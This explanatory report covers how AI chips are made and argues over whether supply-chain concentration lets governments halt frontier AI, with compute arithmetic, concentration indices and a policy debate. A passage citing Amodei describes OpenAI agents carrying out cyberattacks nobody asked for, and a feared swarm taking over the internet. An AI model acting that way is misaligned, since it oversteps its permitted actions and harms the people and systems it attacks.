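# Chip supply-chain concentration as evidence that frontier AI can still be halted

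## How AI chips are made and what a halt would stop

AI chips, also called accelerators, are data-centre processors specialised for training and running AI models. Developers of the most capable systems use hundreds of thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. The leading designer is American, the leading factory owner is Taiwanese, most of the memory makers are Korean, and a single Dutch firm makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Some people who want governments to stop the development of more capable AI base their case on this concentration. A production step with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because whoever controls the suppliers controls every later step. Judging that case requires some knowledge of how the chips are made, what developers do with them, and what a halt would stop. A "halt" here means a temporary or indefinite stop to training more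 capable AI.

### From a design to a data centre

An AI chip starts as a design. Nvidia, in California, leads this step; Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China also design their own chips. Engineers decide what the circuit has to do, and specialised software turns their description into a physical layout. This takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Engineers draw the layout to rules specific to one manufacturer's process, so a designer who loses access to that manufacturer cannot send the same files to another.

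Most chip designers own no factories. They send their design files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the chips, mostly in Taiwan. Fabrication starts with photomasks, which are plates that carry the circuit pattern like a stencil, and wafers, which are polished discs of very pure silicon 300 mm across. Machines coat a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project the mask's pattern onto it, wash away the parts the light has changed, and etch the material underneath through the gaps. Then they strip the coating and start on the next layer. The projection step is called lithography, and the Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of lithography machines. Other tools implant impurities to change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat, and clean it. The process takes hundreds of steps, and a speck of dirt at any of them can ruin a chip.

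The processor needs memory fast enough to keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips connected by vertical wiring through the silicon, made by SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. It is the most expensive part of an AI chip and was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which mounts them beside the processor on a shared slice of densely wired silicon, a step called advanced packaging. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a standard unit of computing power, carries six stacks around one processor, though most versions use only five.

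Contract manufacturers, the largest of which is Taiwan's Foxconn, then build the packaged chips into servers and racks. These go into a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them. One chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of AI export controls, uses a cluster of 100,000 chips as its working unit of frontier computing and estimates that one costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid. Some sites are far bigger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of the data centre of that name in Memphis, Tennessee, estimated in August 2026 that the site held the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and drew 946 megawatts.

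### Why EUV machines are hard to copy

The Rayleigh criterion, which ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* uses to explain the company's optics, gives the smallest line width a lithography machine can print. It is usually written as k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k is a factor for the rest of the process that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Finer lines therefore need shorter wavelengths or wider optics. The most advanced form of the older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV), uses a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) uses 13.5 nanometres.

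Nearly all the difficulty comes from that second number. No lamp or laser emits such light directly. ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age* describes a source in which a generator fires 60,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to spread it out and then to heat it to about 220,000°C, and the resulting plasma gives off EUV light. Air and glass both absorb that light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the beam with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and still reflects at most 70% of the light that reaches it. The newsletter writer Winston counts about eleven reflections on the way to the wafer, which would leave about 2% of the light. The mirrors also have to be so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its tallest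 bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre high.

Someone who understood all this would still be far from having a usable machine. The light source in ASML's 2010 prototype delivered one watt, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*, and customers could do little with the machine except experiment. ASML took until 2018 to reach 250 watts, enough to expose 125 wafers an hour, which made the machine worth buying. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, date ASML's first EUV tools to 2006 and commercial chip production using EUV to 2019. They warn against counting a working light source, or a few chips made under controlled conditions, as success, because volume production is far harder and requires years of joint work between the toolmaker and the chipmaker.

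The knowledge needed to build an EUV machine is also spread across many companies. ASML buys roughly 80% of its materials and parts from 5,100 suppliers. Two German companies, ZEISS and TRUMPF, supply the mirrors and the laser respectively, and the mirrors and their mountings alone have over 35,000 parts. A country that wanted its own EUV machine would have to reproduce the expertise of these suppliers as well as ASML's.

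### How immersion DUV reaches 7 nm

Immersion DUV machines put a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which widens the usable cone of light and raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With k at its minimum of 0.25, the formula gives lines and gaps each about 36 nanometres wide, or one line every 72 nanometres. Chips of the "7 nm" generation (the name matches no particular dimension) need lines roughly every 30 to 40 nanometres in their densest layers.

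Chipmakers close the gap by making several lines from each one they print. They print a row of temporary ridges, coat the ridges with a thin film, and remove everything except the film on the ridges' side walls. Each ridge has two sides, so this leaves twice as many lines at half the spacing. Repeating the process with those lines as the ridges doubles the count again. Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning*, a page from an American equipment maker, describes the full sequence as one lithography step and two film depositions for a fourfold gain in resolution. Extra exposures then cut the lines to length and open holes for the vertical wiring.

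Using immersion machines instead of EUV takes longer and spoils more chips. Small errors in film thickness leave the lines unevenly spaced, and it takes about three immersion layers to replace one EUV layer. But TSMC used this method to begin making 7 nm chips in 2018, the year before commercial production with EUV started. Low and colleagues judge that a chipmaker without EUV cannot effectively go below 7 nm. China's most advanced factories, which have never received an EUV machine, are at that generation now. Nvidia's A100 was a 7 nm chip, and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on 25,000 of them. A halt that blocked only EUV would still let chipmakers produce 7 nm chips.

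### Training a model and running it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Usually, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, calculate how the parameters should change, and exchange results, so that all of them start the next round with the same updated parameters. The chips must wait for one another in every round, so they need very fast links, and a few faulty chips can hold up the rest. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes machines built for this purpose, the current one of which joins 9,216 chips into a single pod. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 model across several pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data centre, and kept them synchronised throughout.

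Running a model means using its parameters to answer requests without changing them. Each request is independent of the others, so a company can serve a huge number of users from separate copies of the model in many places. A model with ten trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills ten terabytes of memory, so a copy fits in one of Nvidia's recent 72-chip racks, which hold 14 to 20 terabytes.

The difference in arithmetic is much larger. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and running takes about two per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. Many models use only some of their parameters on any given token, and only those count. A plausible model for 2026 uses 1.2 trillion parameters at a time and learns from 144 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 10^27 operations,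 while a thousand-token answer takes about 2.4 × 10^15, some 400 billion times fewer. A single H100 would need roughly 80,000 years for the training, so a developer who wants the model this year has to spread the work over a great many chips.

The same chips are used to train AI models and to run them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, for research and serving customers combined. A company can move machines between the two uses when it likes. The distinction has also blurred, because a large part of modern training consists of running the model on problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed.

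### From chips to FLOP

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of them is the standard measure of a training run's size. The conversion from hardware is a multiplication:

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

An H100 performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training runs lose time to communication, memory and faults, and a reasonable estimate is that they achieve 40% of that rate, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. Each chip then performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, and 10,000 H100s running for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10^25.

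Arithmetic precision matters when comparing estimates. Developers increasingly train in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the H100's rated speed is 1,979 trillion operations a second. That is about double the speed used above, so using it would roughly double every figure above. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit rating to express other chips as H100-equivalents.

The training compute of the largest runs is known only from estimates. In autumn 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI considers that figure significantly uncertain because xAI's public statements are often vague. It also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so newer models have very probably passed Grok 4. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Vladimir Nesov estimates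 the 2026 frontier at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Nesov explained in a comment on *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that this assumes 200,000 H100s, or their equivalent in Amazon's chips, running for three months at 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic. Nesov infers what the companies could have trained from how much electrical power they have. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two either way, but it is still a better guide to scale in 2026 than the Grok 4 figure.

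### Three things people call a halt

A training cap forbids any training run that exceeds a set number of FLOP or uses a cluster above a set size. Factories can keep making AI chips, and people can keep using existing models. A cap expressed in FLOP does not by itself limit the number of chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s reaches 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and 1,000 H100s reach the same total in 1,000 days. To enforce a cap, governments have to know who holds large numbers of chips and what those chips are computing.

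A production stop, which ends the manufacture of new AI chips, is the only form of halt that a few orders to ASML, TSMC and the memory makers could bring about directly. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it simple and argues that inspectors could let factories keep making phone chips and other ordinary products. A production stop would cut off much of the growth in training compute. IAPS cites an estimate that about 40% of that growth has come from using more chips and 27% from better ones, with the rest from longer runs. Chips already sold would remain available. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, enough for more than sixty simultaneous runs of the size Nesov describes. Leading chips have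 typically trained their last frontier model about four years after release, but they retire because better ones replace them. A production stop would prevent that replacement, so existing chips would stay in use longer.

A shutdown turns off the chips already in data centres. It is the most complete of the three options and the most disruptive, since it also takes existing AI services offline. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a milder option, in which known chips keep running existing models while inspectors with physical access check that nobody is using them to develop new ones. The site also calls for legal limits on research into more efficient methods, because each improvement reduces the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run.

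## The argument that a halt is possible because few firms make the chips

People who think governments could still halt frontier AI disagree about what form the halt should take and how long it should last, but most of them argue from the chip supply chain in much the same way. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier training, which means training a model at or near the largest scale and highest capability of its time, needs vast numbers of AI chips.
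2. Only a few firms can make those chips, or the machines and memory they depend on.
3. Governments can direct those firms.
4. Anyone cut off from those firms would need many years to build a substitute supply chain.
5. So governments can still halt frontier training.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If a few hundred chips were enough to train a frontier model, it would hardly matter who made them. If China could replace TSMC within a year, an order to TSMC would only move production elsewhere. The premises also have to stay true for as long as the halt lasts.

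### From checking training runs to stopping them

The argument comes from research on how governments could regulate AI through computing power, though much of that research aimed at something milder than a halt. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for one country to check that another was obeying a rule on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare the snapshots with the developer's records. Officials would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly collect enough to evade the rule. By early 2024 researchers in the field had four reasons for regulating chips rather than data or algorithms: inspectors can detect them, governments can withhold them, anyone can count them, and very few companies make them.

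It is doubtful that such control can be selective. *Draconian measures can increase the risk* describes its author's months-long search for a way to block only the excessively risky uses of chips while preserving everyone else's privacy and freedom, which Shavit had also hoped was possible. The author, who advised the US government on chip export controls, concluded that there was probably no such mechanism.

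In the April 2026 essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues for reducing the number of AI chips. Krueger once saw only two choices, a government that spies on everything people do or a world where terrorists can get AI-designed bioweapons. In 2023, Krueger came to think there was a third: because AI progress depended on trillions of dollars of hardware, governments could get rid of the chips and the factories that make them.

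### The argument in 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group Yudkowsky founded, gives one of the fuller statements of the case on *If Anyone Builds It*. It expects that even a technologically advanced country would need over a decade to replicate the supply chain. It also argues that the steps are so interdependent that governments could rule out a secret second chain by watching a few key suppliers. MIRI describes its proposals as first drafts that nobody should treat as authoritative.

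Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) writes that the industrial process behind advanced AI is large and mostly traceable, like the one behind nuclear weapons. Countries that signed the treaty would ban superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter anyone else from building it. Miotti points out that Western countries and like-minded democracies control the supply chain.

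The campaign group PauseAI, in *Building the Pause Button*, calls it "great news for governance" that some components have only one maker. The same page lists China's SMEE beside ASML as a maker of lithography machines, so one of the few suppliers it names is outside the reach of Western governments. The argument has also spread beyond campaigners. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday (2026) presented it to newspaper readers in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, published in October through the commentary service Project Syndicate, under a subheading about severe bottlenecks in the supply of AI chips. Barry Eichengreen is an economist with no history in the pause movement.

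Krueger's latest version of the argument requires less international agreement than Miotti's. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) calls for an indefinite international moratorium but argues that it would not require trusting China. Under the proposal, a "hardwired pause" that Krueger designed with 26 researchers, chipmakers would stop producing today's AI chips and instead produce chips that can only run approved models.

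China would have to sign any treaty that covers it, but an order to stop making chips needs only the governments with authority over the main suppliers, which are the United States and its allies. Halting production this way could begin without a summit, but it would be incomplete from the start because Chinese factories would keep making chips at the 7 nm generation.

Advocates also disagree about what a government could find. MIRI thinks states could detect every relevant data centre as long as a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips to train. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that data centres are easy to hide, unlike chip factories. It compares the chip supply chain to that of uranium and calls for a full stop to making and selling new accelerators for training clusters. If the post is right about data centres, a production stop is the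 only halt that governments could enforce well, and chips sold beforehand would seriously weaken it because they could still be used in hidden data centres. If MIRI is right, governments could also enforce a cap on training.

The advocates agree that the opportunity is temporary. MIRI writes that stopping gets "harder every month", because chips keep spreading and better algorithms reduce the number needed for a dangerous training run. AI systems that automate parts of AI research would make it harder still. Miotti thinks the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor within a few years. Campaigners have an incentive to say that time is running out, because it gives people a reason to act now. The claim may still be true, and it can be tested by checking whether the number of chips needed falls. Even if the argument that a halt is possible is sound in 2026, it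 may no longer be sound in 2030.

### What the premises leave out

All four premises are about making new chips, but developers already have many. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold enough chips by the end of 2025 for more than sixty simultaneous training runs at the 2026 frontier. Stopping production would therefore halt frontier training only if governments could also find the existing chips and control how they are used. MIRI accepts this and proposes inspections, but shorter statements of the argument tend to omit the requirement. Meeting it is much harder than ordering TSMC to stop production, because factories are few and cannot move, while the chips are spread across many owners and countries.

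The argument also assumes that nobody has yet trained the dangerous model. A trained model fits in a single rack of chips, and stopping ASML would do nothing about copies that had already been stolen or were on servers in several countries. MIRI concedes that AI systems able to do AI research could be easy to copy and might not need much hardware to run. Nobody knows in advance which training run will produce such a system, so MIRI concludes that governments would have to stop essentially all AI research and development well before AI reaches a level that people could agree was dangerous.

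Stopping chip production would also take years to reduce the computing power in use, which may be too slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. If he is right about the timing, control over chip factories would come too late to prevent the first danger, and governments would need power over the data centres.

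"A halt is possible" can mean that the physical and legal tools for a halt exist or, more strongly, that a halt has a realistic chance of happening. Supply-chain concentration directly supports the weaker claim, because it is evidence that a small number of governments could stop chip production. It is not evidence that they will. It supports the stronger claim only by making a halt easier to enforce, which reduces the political will required.

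The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, discusses this last effect at length. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) notes that governments are less likely to set up a system of restraint if they can foresee that it will fail. Showing that enforcement could work removes one reason for not trying. The argument from concentration is therefore partly an attempt to create the political will for a halt, which is missing now.

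### The dispute of September 2026

Opponents can point to what happened when the industry itself asked governments for much less than a halt. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development (Hsiao, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, 2026). On 12 September Amodei published a plan for "pacing". Its first step is to place outside evaluators in each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. The aim was to gain perhaps a year or two for safety work to catch up.

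The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly endorsed the idea by that night, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia is one of the few firms that a halt would depend on, so governments should expect at least Nvidia to resist.

Governments were much less receptive to a slowdown than the AI companies. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected one because he said America must stay ahead of China. At a summit in New Delhi that same weekend, President Xi offered developing economies a China-led network for open-source AI. Trump later called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy. European governments said that halting AI was not an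 option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit on both the United States and China might be unachievable.

Distrust of Anthropic added to the difficulty. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already pointed out that the company called for a slowdown or temporary pause in June, days after reportedly filing to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), an American critic of the industry, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and asked why the industry should regulate itself. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating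 Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

In the autumn of 2026 the American president, whose cooperation nearly every version of a halt requires, turned down a proposal that would have let training continue. That is strong evidence about political will at the time, but much weaker evidence about whether the chip supply chain gives governments the means to halt AI. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Its reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The last two are reasons for not wanting a halt, and the first assumes that a halt would leave China free to continue. Amodei also wants the United States to maintain its export controls, which makes sense only if Washington can use chip supply against a rival.

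The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* more directly disputes that governments have such power. It argues that capital, fear and expertise drive the race, that no single regulator controls them, and that governments should concentrate on the most dangerous uses of AI. Its main example is a June 2026 order in which the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most capable models. The company could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and it noted that the vulnerability behind the order could already be reproduced in rival systems.

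The example supports both sides. The order did not remove the capability from the world, because it applied to one developer and the others carried on. But it showed that Washington can take a leading company's best products off the market, in this case for twenty days by Parekh's count. Although expertise is widely distributed, as the institute argues, few firms have advanced chip factories, so an order to those firms would affect every developer that buys from them.

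### Whether the will could appear in time

The usual reply to the September dispute is that political will can change quickly but industrial capacity cannot. A president can reverse a position in a week, while a rival supply chain would take over ten years to build if MIRI's estimate is right. Carlsmith calls widespread political will the first and most central bottleneck, and thinks people rely too much on the present political climate when they judge what is feasible. AI could soon affect most people's lives directly, and more evidence of its dangers could accumulate. Carlsmith cites a precedent from Yudkowsky and Soares, who note that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars in the Second World War. This shows that states can make huge efforts, but it is a weaker guide to AI because the Allies were fighting enemies that had already attacked,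 and many officials do not yet believe that AI is a threat on that scale.

Within weeks, the administration that had dismissed the plan as a conspiracy took two related steps, though neither limits training. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the first, a new incident hotline between the United States and China. He also mentions the second, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes measures similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

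*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Thinking AI is developing too fast is very different from wanting to close the factories that make its chips, and respondents may have had jobs or electricity prices in mind.

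In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further than the White House and introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Krueger admits that many people dismissed the bill as a messaging exercise but argues that the November midterm elections changed its prospects. Voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures about data centres. In Texas, they replaced Governor Greg Abbott with Gina Hinojosa, whose campaign focused on an immediate moratorium on building data centres. Representative Yassamin Ansari said afterwards that a pause on advanced AI development should top the Democratic agenda on the first day of the new Congress.

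Krueger is an advocate as well as a researcher, and the election results need more caution than the article gives them. People often vote against a data centre because they don't want a large building that uses a lot of water nearby, and a company that loses one site can look for another. Krueger acknowledges this when arguing that a construction moratorium isn't enough. The bill is better evidence because it addresses AI development itself. It shows that members of Congress now think a pause is worth proposing publicly, but not that a majority would vote for one. Supporters would also need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers.

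The reply therefore works only if governments become willing to halt AI while they still can. If a serious incident happened in 2027, the supply chain might be about as concentrated as it is now. Ten years later, Chinese factories might be making competitive chips, and models might need far fewer of them. Carlsmith favours "building the brakes", which means giving governments the option to restrain AI before they have decided to do so. For chips, this could mean starting to track them now, as MIRI recommends even for states that are not yet convinced of the danger.

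### Between a halt and a race

Carlsmith argues that the United States and China may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. This apparent dilemma is a common reason for pessimism about a halt. In his example, which uses invented numbers, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly, in which case neither side dominates afterwards.

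If the rival is racing, racing too lowers the risk of extinction from 60% to 50% and gives you a chance to win, which is better for you if humanity survives. If the rival is going slowly, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and most governments that believed these figures would think no victory worth the extra 40 points. Each side's best choice is to do what the other does, so a race and a mutual slowdown are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The outcome depends heavily on what each side expects, and a government that announces that China will never cooperate may help to make it true. Carlsmith adds that a leader who does not believe in the danger would race regardless, and several reactions in September fit that description.

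Chip concentration matters in such a game because it makes it easier for each side to check that the other is going slowly, and harder for the other to race. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib therefore wants Washington to be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage China to accept a mutual deal. Krueger, by contrast, relies on chip design to make an agreement work without trust.

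The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, takes a position between Amodei and the advocates of an indefinite halt. The group does not think anyone can prevent superintelligence. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 through a verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* reported. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) suggested that domestic regulation could come first. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and may steal American methods, so slower progress in the United States would slow China too.

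By December the group's recommendation had become more forceful. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland wants the United States to resume as slowly as it can without losing. Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about time, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that stopping and then resuming from a worse position looks like a blunder. Leicht still expects governments to try some form of pacing soon, although nobody has settled what pacing means in practice.

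Carlsmith expects that a large coalition could use control over computing power to prevent catastrophic AI for at least a few years, and perhaps decently longer. He doubts it could do so for decades, because restrictions on chips do not stop people from finding better algorithms. At the rate of improvement he cites, an outlaw project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years. That rate might fall during a halt, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or rise if AI took over the research. Carlsmith thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for safety work, so the time limit is a much bigger problem for people who want a permanent ban than for those who want time for that work.

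Enforcement also carries political risks. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the institutions needed to impose a global pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent tyranny, and opposes a pause even if governments could achieve one. Carlsmith shares some of this concern, especially where one country enforces restraint through military dominance, and finds the surveillance needed to police algorithmic research much scarier than controls on chips. Krueger's proposal to get rid of the hardware is attractive mainly because inspectors at a few dozen factories would learn very little about what ordinary people do with their computers. But the more chips that remain in use after production stops, and the fewer of them a dangerous project needs, the further beyond the factories inspectors would have to look.

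## Measuring how concentrated each step of production is

The claim that only a few firms can make AI chips covers at least six separate markets, from design software to packaging, and some are far more concentrated than others. Economists compare markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use when they review mergers. To calculate it, take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

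index = (share of firm 1)² + (share of firm 2)² + (share of firm 3)² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. It reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one firm has the whole market, and is 100 when a hundred firms have 1% each. A firm with 90% contributes 8,100 on its own, and the rest of the market adds little, whether it is a single rival with 10% (which adds 100) or ten rivals with 1% each (which add 10 in total). Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so 8,100 is equivalent to about 1.2 firms. American agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

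Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to the whole chain behind AI, from minerals to finished models. Frontier model developers score around 490, the same as a market split equally among about twenty firms. Cloud computing scores 1,410, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000. Advocates of a halt therefore have good reason to focus on chips, because orders to developers would have to reach many more firms.

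### Current shares at each step

Akimitsu's figures vary in age. The packaging share is from 2025, and the HBM score of 4,174 matches market shares from the last quarter of that year. But two widely quoted figures need replacing: Taiwan's 92% share of leading-edge fabrication and a single firm's 86% share of AI accelerators. The text cites a 2021 report for both, although a note to one table presents them as 2025 figures.

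For accelerators, Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia 65.5% of the computing power that the five main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google had about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei 3%, which gives an index of about 4,800. Part of the drop from 86% may come from counting computing power instead of sales, since sales shares leave out most of Google's chips, which Google long kept for its own data centres. Computing power is the better measure for judging a halt, because a chip can train a model whether or not anyone sold it. The shares are still estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which uses the same unit, gives ranges of about 1.5 times in either direction for most of its figures, and its Amazon figures are the least certain.

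In fabrication, TSMC took 72.5% of contract chipmakers' revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%. The index for this step is about 5,350. These figures understate TSMC's position in advanced chips because they include simple chips for cars and household appliances, which many firms can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, says that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips (processors rather than memory). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names Samsung and Intel as the only other firms making chips below 7 nm as of 2023.

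HBM has become less concentrated. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% in the second quarter of 2026, for an index of about 3,900, down from about 4,800 a year earlier. The index cannot fall below 3,333 while there are only three makers, so most of the possible decline has already happened. SK Hynix may since have lost its lead. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. The estimate is rough because Bernstein based it on regional export statistics.

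The measured concentration of design software depends heavily on how an analyst defines the market. A TrendForce forecast for 2025 gave Cadence 32%, Synopsys 30% and Siemens 13%, for an index of about 2,100. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, put the three firms' combined share at over 85%. Scaling up the individual shares to total 85% raises the index to about 2,700. Even that is too low for AI chips, because Kundojjala and colleagues also say that designers of every advanced chip use these three firms' software.

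The packaging score, by contrast, could overstate concentration. CoWoS, the process used for current AI chips, is TSMC's name for its own technology, so TSMC would dominate a "CoWoS market" almost by definition. Intel and Samsung have comparable methods, but *How to Catch a GPU* finds no current alternative with similar scale or yield (the fraction of units that work), so the high score probably reflects a real shortage of substitutes.

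| Step | Largest suppliers | Index by firm | Home government | Years to build a substitute outside China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design tools | Cadence 32%, Synopsys 30%, Siemens 13% (2025 forecast) | 2,100 to 2,700 | United States; Germany for Siemens | Perhaps 10 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5% (late 2025) | 4,800 | United States | 2 to 3, but rivals already exist |
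| EUV lithography | ASML 100% (2026) | 10,000 | Netherlands | 13 or more |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, nearly all; 72.5% of all contract chipmaking (mid-2026) | Above 5,350 | Taiwan | 4 to 5 for an experienced firm's new plant; 5 to 10 for a new firm |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (mid-2026) | 3,900 | South Korea; United States for Micron | About 10 for a new maker |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC 90% (2025) | 8,100 | Taiwan | About 4 |

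The last column contains rough estimates based on how long comparable projects took. ASML took 13 years to get from its first EUV tools to commercial chip production. TSMC announced its first advanced American factory in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024. Jouppi and colleagues say that an accelerator takes two to three years to design, make and deploy. The American firm Amkor announced a packaging plant in Arizona in 2023 and planned to open it in 2028. The HBM estimate is based on ordinary memory, where the Chinese company CXMT, founded in 2016, had reached 10% of the market by mid-2026. The figure for design tools is close to a guess, because the leading firms all trace back to the 1980s and no newcomer has caught up with them.

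Each estimate assumes that the other steps keep working. A new chipmaker could replace TSMC in five to ten years only if ASML sold it machines. If ASML had stopped too, someone would first have to develop another EUV machine or an equivalent. ASML's old rivals Nikon and Canon never brought an EUV machine to market. In October 2025 the American start-up Substrate said it had printed comparably fine patterns using X-rays from a particle accelerator and planned to make chips by 2028. ASML's history suggests this date is very optimistic.

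These times might also shorten in an emergency. Building a rival to TSMC is a poor investment today because TSMC would probably be cheaper and better. If governments closed TSMC, even mediocre AI chips would sell for high prices, so new projects would attract much more money than those in the table, which had to compete with the market leader.

### What market shares leave out

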